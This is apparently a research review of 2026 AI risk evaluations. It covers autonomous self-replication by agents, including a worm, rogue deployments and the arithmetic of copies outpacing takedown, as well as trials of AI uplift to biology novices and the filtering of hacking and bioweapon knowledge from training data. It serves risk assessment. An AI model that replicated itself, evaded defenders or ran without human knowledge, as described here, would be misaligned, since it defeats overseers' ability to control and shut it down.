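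Small models did badly in earlier tests of hacking and replication. Guan and colleagues think this was mainly because the models lacked knowledge, though many researchers had concluded that they weren't capable enough to be dangerous. Guan and colleagues' worm used a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and they argue that giving it the missing facts at the right time made up for much of the difference between it and a larger model.

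If a small model that fails because it lacks a technique can succeed by looking the technique up, low scores on closed-book tests are less reassuring. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model's training data would also protect less against an agent that can read the same facts online. But access to information isn't enough for a model that can't detect that its plan has failed, because it can't work out what to look up.

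The researchers responsibly withheld parts of their method, including how the agent organised its reasoning and which tools it had. As a result, readers can't tell how much of the adapting the model did and how much the researchers had built into the software around it. The researchers also gave the worm nothing to help it hide and did not tell it to cover its tracks, so the experiment shows how far such a worm can spread but not how long it would last once people were looking for it.

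### Staying ahead of removal

Whether a population of copies survives depends on two rates. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), which sets out levels of independence for AI agents, gives the condition for persistence as:

**λ_spawn > λ_takedown**

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which new copies start and λ_takedown is the rate at which defenders remove them. Suppose 100 copies each produce a new one every ten days on average, and defenders remove 5% of all copies a day. The population grows by about 5% a day and reaches roughly 400 after four weeks. If the defenders then learn what to look for and start removing 20% a day, the population shrinks to about 25 over the next four weeks.

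Copying quickly is the easier part of autonomous replication. Each replication in Palisade's test took 30 to 60 minutes, while the security company Mandiant has put the median time for a business to detect an intrusion at ten days. At one attempt an hour, a copy that lasted ten days could make 240 attempts, and would need only one success to replace itself. Real copies might not last that long, because moving 119 gigabytes and occupying an expensive processor leaves traces that a machine's owner could notice, although companies that work with AI routinely do both.

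Making copies faster than they are removed is harder once defenders respond. Defenders can slow the spread by repairing the flaw that the copies rely on, or speed up removal by learning to recognise the copies. The Toronto worm offers some evidence that an agent can get around repairs, because it could try another weakness where an ordinary worm would have stopped. Neither the worm nor Palisade's agents provide evidence on whether agents can keep evading detection. *Self-Sovereign Agent* reserves its highest level for agents that can change their own strategies, tools and code as conditions change, and places agents that only replicate and persist one level below.

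Some researchers have begun to test survival directly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a simulation in which an automated process periodically shuts down services to free up resources. This is more realistic than a test without interference, but a scheduled process is much easier to deal with than a person hunting for the copies.

Opposition from people was also the main reason for METR's low estimate of the risk in late 2025. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about two hours and 42 minutes on software tasks, at 50% reliability. Even on an aggressive projection, the time horizon of OpenAI's models would stay below 20 hours until spring 2026. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts the time horizon needed for replication at weeks. METR also expected that an agent trying to avoid the police and fraud investigators would need reliability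 far above 50%. It pointed out that agents that could solve hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

That forecast covered only six months and has expired. METR's newer *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents based on the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring. An agent inside an AI company has one advantage over a worm, because it doesn't have to buy or steal computing power from outside.

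METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Companies could withdraw from the exercise without public notice and ask for details to be removed, so the report may have missed the worst cases. The models in the report also predate GPT-6 Astra and that model's success on Zero Energy.

### Does replication need its own threshold?

In 2024 METR gave lower priority to a separate threshold for replication. AI companies moved in the same direction. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy at first listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company reduced it to a "checkpoint" that didn't require those safeguards, and in 2026 it dropped replication from the relevant thresholds. OpenAI moved replication from the capabilities it tracks to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company can release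 a model.

Although the threshold was a lower priority, METR still named rogue replication in November 2025 as one of two main precursors to a serious risk of AI takeover. The other was AI systems that greatly speed up AI research.

A separate threshold for replication is useful only if it catches dangers that the others would miss, and the 2026 studies offer evidence on both sides. They mostly measure hacking and system administration, so a company that already restricts models for their hacking ability would restrict many of the same models anyway. But a test that stopped at the break-in would have rated Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 as equals, since both almost always took control of Palisade's servers. Only the later stages showed that one was 14 times as likely as the other to leave a working copy behind. That is a good reason to keep measuring replication separately, even for a company that doesn't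 base its release decisions on the result.

The results are stronger evidence against the idea that addressing replication can wait because it is far off. Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 came out nine months apart. Company thresholds also can't restrain open-weight models that people have already downloaded, including every model that copied itself in the Fudan and Palisade tests.

Raising money without help and surviving determined opposition remain almost untested, and a dedicated threshold could add these abilities to those that existing thresholds cover. Testing them on real services would mean deceiving real companies. It would be safer to let copies of an agent run in an isolated network for several weeks while skilled people try to find and remove them. That would cost far more than another test of copying, but it would show whether the agent can adapt when defenders change tactics.

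## Biological weapons assistance: what trials with novices found

An AI agent can break into a network or copy itself to another machine using only computers, but making a biological weapon requires a person working in a laboratory. A model can find information, write a plan and suggest why an experiment failed. The person has to handle the samples, notice when something looks wrong and describe it well enough for the model to help, and so does much of the adapting.

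This makes a model's own ability a poor guide to the danger. According to METR, by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That doesn't show whether someone who had never worked in a laboratory could use its answers. To learn that, researchers have to measure how much better novices do with a model than with the internet alone.

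Two studies published in 2026 compared novices who had AI models with novices who did not. Those with models did about four times as well in one study and no better in the other.

### Can written instructions replace practice?

Laboratory work depends on many judgements that a beginner may get wrong however clear the instructions are, just as a new baker may not recognise by touch when dough has been kneaded enough. Researchers disagree about how much of a barrier this tacit knowledge is to somebody who wants to make a weapon.

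Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, argue that popular fears exceed the evidence. Information is only an early requirement, and an attacker also needs materials, equipment, laboratory skill and a way to release the weapon. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They found three studies that compared models with the internet. Two, with 45 and 100 participants, found no statistically significant uplift. The third, by Anthropic, reported minor uplift but gave too little detail for outsiders to judge it. Four of the 13 researchers behind the review worked for Cohere or Mistral, AI developers with an interest in the conclusion.

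Brent and McKelvey (2025) take nearly the opposite view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the think tank RAND. They think that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. From such cases they list what a technical project needs to succeed, and argue that a model can put these things into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about a demanding laboratory task and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

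Neither argument settles the matter. Brent and McKelvey's dialogues are evidence of what a model can explain, but a novice might still fail with a perfect explanation. The studies in Peppin and colleagues' review mostly tested information and planning, so they can't show what happens in a laboratory. A study that finds no significant effect may also have been too small to detect one. Few published studies had tested novices doing the laboratory work themselves, and those had been short or had ten or fewer participants.

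### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger test between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a randomised controlled trial, meaning that participants were randomly assigned to work with or without the models. The 153 participants had no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. They could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

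One group of 76 people could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everybody took a four-hour course on using models before learning which group they were in.

The trial had five tasks, and the three core ones were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together these three resemble the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the researchers chose them so that nobody had to handle a dangerous virus. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions. Participants had to work out which materials they needed from a stock list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

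| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The main result, in the top row, shows no benefit from the models (*P* = 0.759). If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter, and also with models more than doubling it.

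The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is reasonable evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

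The other results slightly favored the model group. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant when the researchers counted everyone. The difference was clearest in growing cells (*P* = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, that difference was significant (*P* = 0.025), and the model group finished this task about six days sooner.

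The team pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that people with AI models would succeed at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as often as people without them (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that there was an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The team chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

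They also divided the work into 22 steps, and on 21 of them, a larger share of the model group succeeded. These results partly repeat the same evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, and the same people attempted several tasks. A more careful analysis estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

Models can help novices with the early steps of a project and still barely change how many finish. Suppose they raise the share of novices who reach the last step from 40% to 60%, but only one in ten of those who reach it can complete it. The share who finish then rises from 4% to 6%. In groups of about 76 people each, that is three finishers versus four or five, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

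### What the novices got from the models

The models seemed most useful for growing cells, a task for which participants could get step-by-step instructions. They often gave wrong answers about assembling DNA, which depended on the particular pieces in stock. The model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often. So the models did better where a standard procedure was enough than where the task required working out an answer for the specific case.

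A specialist might have spotted the errors, but Hong and colleagues suggest that novices lacked the background to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or to know what to ask next. Some also made little use of what the models could do, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph, which might have let a model comment on what they were seeing. But heavier users did no better at growing cells than light users, so more of the same kind of use probably wouldn't have helped.

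Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it with the internet alone. Techniques that are hard to describe in writing can be easy to show on video. Growing cells was easier than many people had thought, with or without AI, while the tasks that stopped most people included one that depended heavily on getting explicit details right. These results complicate the dispute over tacit knowledge because they are hard to explain if tacit knowledge is a single barrier that novices either can or cannot overcome.

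Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with access to the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

### How far the result reaches

In some ways the trial was easier than a real attempt. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which somebody acting alone would have to obtain. Participants never had to combine the tasks into one project, and some tasks were simpler than the real work.

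In other ways the trial was harder. Participants had eight weeks, could not ask anyone for help online and were not allowed to study the tasks between sessions, whereas a determined attacker could practise for a year. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

The trial's largest limitation is that its models are now more than a year old. Participants began with systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* limits its conclusion to mid-2025 and treats the result as evidence against a large effect, with signs of a modest one.

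Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Luca Righetti, who helped run it, explains some of the reasons in an essay for METR. The trial cost $1.9 million, which he doesn't consider the main obstacle, since leading sets of biology test questions cost similar amounts. But it took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti proposes running a trial about every six months, separate from the release of any one model, to check whether the quicker tests are still informative.

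That schedule works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a trial produces worrying results, so it would be much less useful for open-weight models.

### Four times as accurate on a computer

The other study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), came from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It gave novices eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without models. Another 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program, and each typically did one task, either with or without models.

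Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them. People with models were therefore right about three and a half times as often, though they still got most of the answers wrong. The paper reports that they were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds.

The questions were hard, however. On one set about practical virology problems, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts who had the internet but no models scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. The comparison is rough because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

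Models alone often did better than novices using models. On a set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices with models scored 25.3%. Novices sometimes distrusted a correct answer or asked in ways that didn't elicit one. An attacker who copied the model's answers might have done better than most of these participants.

On one long task, the models gave no advantage. The average score was 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. The researchers had given every participant the published paper the task was based on, and Zhang and colleagues think this made the task a test of reading rather than of searching for information. If they are right, much of the uplift on other tasks came from finding existing written information, which is recall. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of this task's instructions, and some models refused to help with it. An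 analysis of the participants' written answers suggests instead that models helped more by correcting major errors than by gathering information, but that estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 6 to 67 percentage points.

The study's samples were also small, participants knew whether they had a model, and a few found test questions posted online. The effect is so large that it is probably real despite these weaknesses, but the estimate of its size may be inaccurate.

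### Why both results can be right

Both studies used systems from about the same time, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models can't explain the difference. The difference also doesn't mean that one of the studies is wrong.

On a computer task, a novice can score full marks by copying a correct answer without understanding it. In a laboratory, the novice has to carry the answer out, and poor technique can ruin a correct plan. A wrong answer there is also a bigger setback than losing one mark on a test, because it may use up several days and leave the novice unsure whether the plan or the execution was at fault.

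The two comparison groups also had different amounts of help from sources other than models. Search engines are not much use for an obscure virology question, which is why people without models scored so low. For hands-on work, a model could add less because the internet group already had videos, which both groups found more useful than any model.

The laboratory trial was too imprecise to show that its effect was close to zero. Its pooled estimate is consistent with success rates up to 2.6 times as high with models as without them, so part of the gap between the studies may be chance. The effect in the laboratory is probably smaller, but nobody knows by how much. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the same two studies and also concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

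These results mostly support Peppin and colleagues' argument as of mid-2025. Models gave novices a great deal of information, but this did not significantly increase the number who completed the laboratory work. Brent and McKelvey's claim that models can guide motivated users now looks too strong if it includes complete beginners with a few weeks to work. It could still be true of people with more skill, more time or better models.

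### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the result before anyone knew it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the predictions of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows the median prediction of how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

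| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. Most forecasters overestimated both how well novices would do alone and how much the models would help. The virologists were the least accurate about success rates, perhaps because specialists forget how hard their work is for a beginner. But they were arguably closer about uplift, since they expected models to raise success by only a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The groups were small, so the differences between them may not mean much.

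Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3% before the result and 0.2% after it. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

This is a small change for a result that surprised most of them, but it makes sense. An outbreak could also start with a laboratory accident or a government programme, not just a beginner using a chatbot. In addition, the trial tested models from 2025, while the question was about 2028.

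The forecasters treated novice skill as relevant to the danger. When they imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded and only 5% of those without, a fivefold uplift, their median estimate of the risk roughly doubled, to 0.7%.

They did not expect to see such a result soon. Their median prediction for people with models was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. That is very little improvement for five years of progress in AI. It makes most sense if the novice's practical skill remains the limiting factor, however much the model knows. The 2030 prediction would look far too low if models became good at watching a novice work and correcting mistakes as they happened, or if automated laboratories did the physical work.

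### Are trained people the greater concern?

Some researchers think that novices are the wrong group to study. A trained biologist can tell a good answer from a bad one, knows what to ask next and already has the manual skills. They may need help with only one or two steps outside their field, and can benefit from a better model as soon as it appears. On this view, a trial that shows novices succeeding would come too late as a warning, because trained people would have been getting dangerous help for some time.

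Novices are worth studying because there are so many of them. Suppose a country has 100 million adults without laboratory training and 100,000 with it, and that the same tiny fraction of each group wants to cause mass harm. Untrained would-be attackers would then outnumber trained ones by 1,000 to one. The trained ones would still be the greater danger if they were more than 1,000 times as likely to succeed, which is plausible as long as untrained people almost never succeed. But if AI models gave untrained attackers even a 1% chance of success, trained attackers could be at most 100 times as likely to succeed, and the untrained group would be the greater danger.

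Trained people are the more urgent concern while novices nearly always fail, but novices could become the larger concern if that changes. The trial gives some reason to think that novices still mostly failed in 2025, so the lack of comparable laboratory trials with trained people is a serious gap. Righetti calls for researchers to start piloting such trials now, though he expects them to be much harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define in original research than in a standard procedure. Experts also differ widely in skill, so chance could easily put the better ones in the same group. Researchers could reduce that problem by comparing each expert with themselves on similar tasks, as Zhang and colleagues did with ten of their novices.

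### What companies found in stronger models

Most of the public evidence on 2026 models comes from their developers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts the models released in July in the company's "High" category for biological and chemical risk. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons, and the higher one if it could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons.

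Anthropic treated Mythos 5, from June 2026, as having reached the lower threshold, while admitting that it was hard to be sure. It had been similarly cautious with Claude Opus 4, adding protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education. Opus 4 was among the models in the Active Site trial, where novices who could use it did not finish significantly more often than those who could not. The precaution was still reasonable, because the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect and the people Anthropic had in mind may be more skilled than the participants.

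It was harder to judge whether Mythos 5 met the higher threshold. In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates were each paired with an expert in using AI models. Each team had 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that plans like these would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI.

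Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Mythos 5.1, a later model, describes a somewhat less striking result from a similar exercise. The specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell whose plans were whose. The specialists' advantage was that they noticed small technical problems the model had not mentioned.

These exercises are consistent with the guess that capable people working outside their own field gain the most from a model. But each exercise involved only five or six teams, had no comparison group working without AI, and produced only written plans. The "generalists" also had doctorates in biology and worked alongside an AI expert, so they were very different from the novices in the Active Site trial.

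Both assessments found the same weakness in the models' advice. Mythos 5.1's plans tended to be optimistic and to understate practical obstacles until somebody objected, and some of its figures were guesses. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. This matches what happened to the novices in 2025, so stronger models had not removed the problem. In a separate trial with Mythos 5, reviewers found critical gaps in all five teams' plans for a catastrophic scenario.

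According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 reliably recombined and extended published knowledge but rarely produced anything that reviewers considered new. It was also poor at recovering from critical errors, which is a failure of adaptation. Anthropic gives both weaknesses as reasons for keeping the model below the higher threshold. A lack of invention offers little protection against known weapons, so it matters more whether the user can make up for the model's mistakes.

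Anthropic did not test the models' biological designs in a laboratory before release, so it doesn't know whether they would have worked. It also notes that models tend to do worse in real settings than in tests with clear scores. The company has reasons to want a reassuring result, but it has restricted its own products when the evidence was uncertain. It also wrote that replacing world-class experts may now be possible in a few areas with Mythos 5.

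Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report adds five cases in which working scientists got around the company's access rules and used Claude for research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. The cases are better evidence that trained people want this help than of how much it adds to the danger. Because a filter can't reliably judge a user's purpose, the company now favours giving the most advanced biological help only to vetted users. Removing the knowledge from a model would deny it to those users too.

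## Removing dangerous knowledge from training data: what remains

If a model can help with an attack only because it memorized certain texts, training it without them should remove most of that ability. The loss should be small if the ability comes from general skill, such as programming. Developers can therefore estimate how much of an ability is recall by comparing a version of the model trained on the dangerous material with one trained without it.

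In the comparisons published so far, models kept most of their hacking ability after dangerous knowledge was removed from their training data. Their knowledge related to biological and similar weapons fell by a third in one experiment and almost to the level of guessing in another. The experiments differed in more than their subject, so these results don't establish that hacking depends mostly on skill and biology mostly on recall.

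### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without the hacking data

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It builds on Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from July. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. It removed both from the training of the version it released and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

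Moonshot then tested models on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each task the agent received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to turn the flaw into a working attack despite the software's usual protections. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
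| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

With the hacking data, K3.1 Pro gained 57.2 percentage points over its predecessor. Without it, the gain was 9.5 points smaller, a reduction of about a sixth, so the material Moonshot removed was probably not the main cause. The rest of the gain probably came from the much larger amount of general training, including training on ordinary programming.

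The figure of a sixth is uncertain, though, because the test may have had only 21 tasks. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks solved out of 21 (7, 19, 17 and 18). If the test was that small, removing the data lowered the score by two tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the released model's ten-task lead over K3.

The scoring also makes the loss look smaller, because a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. If all tasks are equally hard and every model had three attempts, the formula for RepliBench's scores, with three attempts in place of ten, gives single-attempt success rates of about 13% for K3, 43% for the released model and 54% for the version with the hacking data. By these estimates, removing the data eliminated more than a quarter of the gain over K3.

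A more basic problem is that K3.1 Pro had already learned from some hacking material. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of K3 with further training, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding more hacking material. A model that had never seen any might have done much worse.

Moonshot also designed the test, ran it and chose what to publish. It promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Outsiders can use them to test the 81%, but not the 90.5%, which comes from a version that was not part of the planned release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, covered only the predecessor. Moonshot deserves some credit, because a company that wanted only to advertise its caution would probably not have published a figure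 that shows how little the removal achieved.

### What filtering did to knowledge of biology

The biology experiments come closer to testing a model that never saw the material, because the researchers trained their models from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used models with 6.9 billion parameters, about a four-hundredth of K3's size. The researchers listed technical terms from some 24,000 documents on weapons-relevant biology and removed any training document that contained at least two of those terms. This filter took out 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a gentler version, a second program rechecked the documents flagged in the final stage and restored the harmless ones, which cut the share removed there to about 5%. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so a filtered model did not do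 worse simply because it had less training data.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%, but they found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that never shows the model the options together and instead measures the probability the model assigns to each one.

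The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and they scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions. They showed no overall loss in reading comprehension, everyday reasoning, or subjects outside biology. Filtering therefore worked very well for facts that a model has to remember.

Anthropic's experiment had a weaker effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training "medium" models, whose exact size the company did not disclose. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the margin over chance shrank by one third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on natural science, code, prose and general knowledge did not drop significantly.

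The two studies needn't conflict. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred toward removing too much, while Chen and colleagues picked a filter setting that spared ordinary science. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model also had so little knowledge of the subject that filtering could not reduce it much.

Their work also shows that a filter can easily fail unnoticed. The classifier that best recognised harmful text in trials on artificial documents needed too much compute to run on everything, so they tried using it to recheck what a classifier needing less compute had flagged. A model trained with this second check scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than a model trained with no filtering. A developer who saw only that result might have concluded that the ability didn't depend on recall, when in fact the filter had failed.

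A follow-up paper, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), found that filtering became more effective as training runs grew, across the models it tested. It used medical knowledge as a stand-in for something dangerous, and removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the knowledge the researchers wanted to keep. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model was as weak on the removed subject as an unfiltered one trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. But K3 is more than 1,500 times larger than that, and the trend may not continue in larger models that reason much better, because they might infer the missing facts from everything else they have read.

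### Giving the facts back

O'Brien and colleagues also gave their models an open-book test. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, which a layperson would find hard without the abstract but easy with it. Given the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and use them. That ability matters because agents can now look things up themselves, as the Toronto worm did when it read security notices.

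O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person can use the tool too, so the model adds little. This is a good argument when the answer is in a single abstract. It is weaker when the person has to know what to search for, or combine ten papers that disagree, because a strong model can do that work for them. It doesn't apply to an agent acting alone, because there is no person whose own reading can be compared with the model's.

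The open-book test was easy by design, so it demonstrates reading comprehension more than adaptation. It doesn't show that a small filtered model with a search tool could guide someone through a difficult experiment. A model that has never studied a subject may misread a paper, miss its errors or not notice that it has found the wrong paper. These experiments don't establish how much background knowledge helps a model that can consult a whole library, which is probably the most important question they leave open.

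O'Brien, the study's lead author, has since become more pessimistic. He writes that filtering alone isn't enough to make open-weight models safe, and that aggressive filtering may work for a while but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". He worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, when a robust solution would also have to stop a model from reasoning about dangerous material that it finds for itself.

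### Is the difference in the subject or in the test?

Moonshot's hacking test was an open-book test as well. The agent had the source code and a hint, and the flaws were recent, so remembering the details of old ones would have been of limited use. The WMDP questions, by contrast, gave the models nothing to work with except what they remembered. The results look different when sorted by type of test:

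| Subject | Model has to remember the facts | Model has the facts in front of it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Lost a third of its margin over chance, or nearly all of it | Still did well |
| Hacking | Not part of Moonshot's test | Lost about a sixth of its gain |

In both subjects, the models kept most of their ability when they had access to the facts. All the large losses were on memory tests, and Moonshot reported no such test for hacking. A filtered K3.1 Pro might have done badly at listing known flaws from memory and still solved 81% of these tasks. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about hacking and biology than it first appears.

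Dangerous knowledge is still likely to be harder to remove in cybersecurity than in some other subjects. Many security flaws are ordinary programming mistakes, such as a program that writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. A model that has learned to find and fix such mistakes has learned much of what it needs to exploit them. To remove that skill, a developer would have to remove much of the programming ability that customers pay for. Anthropic raises the same difficulty in its research on GRAM, an experimental method for controlling access to abilities with both good and harmful uses. It writes that some of these abilities might be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

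Some researchers who filtered toxic text out of training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Their explanation doesn't mention hacking, but a skill that a model can learn from millions of ordinary programs should be similarly hard to filter out.

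The same reasoning applies to parts of biology. Working out why cells have died in a dish is much the same problem in a vaccine laboratory as in a weapons programme, and WMDP-Bio doesn't test the ability to solve it. O'Brien and colleagues say that the benchmark measures related factual knowledge, not the ability to help with a weapon. In the Active Site trial, novices with access to the whole internet still mostly failed, so missing facts were not the only obstacle. A filter that brings a model's WMDP-Bio score down to chance may remove the help that such novices needed least. It would do more to hinder someone with good laboratory skills who lacks a few specific facts and doesn't know where to find them.

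To separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the type of test, researchers would have to train one large model without security texts and another without biology texts, then give both models memory tests and open-book tasks. Small models wouldn't work because they would probably fail the hacking tasks with or without the data. The experiment would therefore be expensive, and the companies that could afford it have little reason to train a frontier model they don't intend to sell.

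### Why removal matters most for open-weight models

AISI points out that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer monitor or withdraw the model. Filtering the training data is one of the few precautions that doesn't depend on a provider monitoring use, because whatever the developer leaves out of training stays out of every copy.

Closed models can benefit from filtering too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model and store it in a separate database that the model could consult only for trusted users. This would make filtering less of a problem for vetted scientists who need the biological knowledge it removes. The approach depends on the model's ability to use information it never learned, and that same ability makes filtering unreliable in an open-weight model.

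How long open-weight models take to catch up determines how soon these precautions matter. The best independent estimate for cyber ability is still AISI's from July 2026, which put them four to seven months behind the best closed models. AISI had earlier cited outside data showing a gap of four to eight months in general ability. Later evidence comes mostly from developers and is mixed. According to Maier, Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, which suggests a lag in hacking of at least that long. But Moonshot's figures put K3.1 Pro ahead of GPT-6 Astra, then less than two months old, on a coding test. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the best score of any model on CyberGym, a test of work with software flaws, when Z.ai ran the test.

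A gap of four to seven months is a reasonable estimate for late 2026, though it may already be shorter for some skills. The estimate can also overstate how long defenders have. At the prices AISI quotes, a full-length attempt at one of its cyber ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was clearly weaker on the ranges, but an attacker who can tolerate failed attempts could run it about 70 times for the same money.

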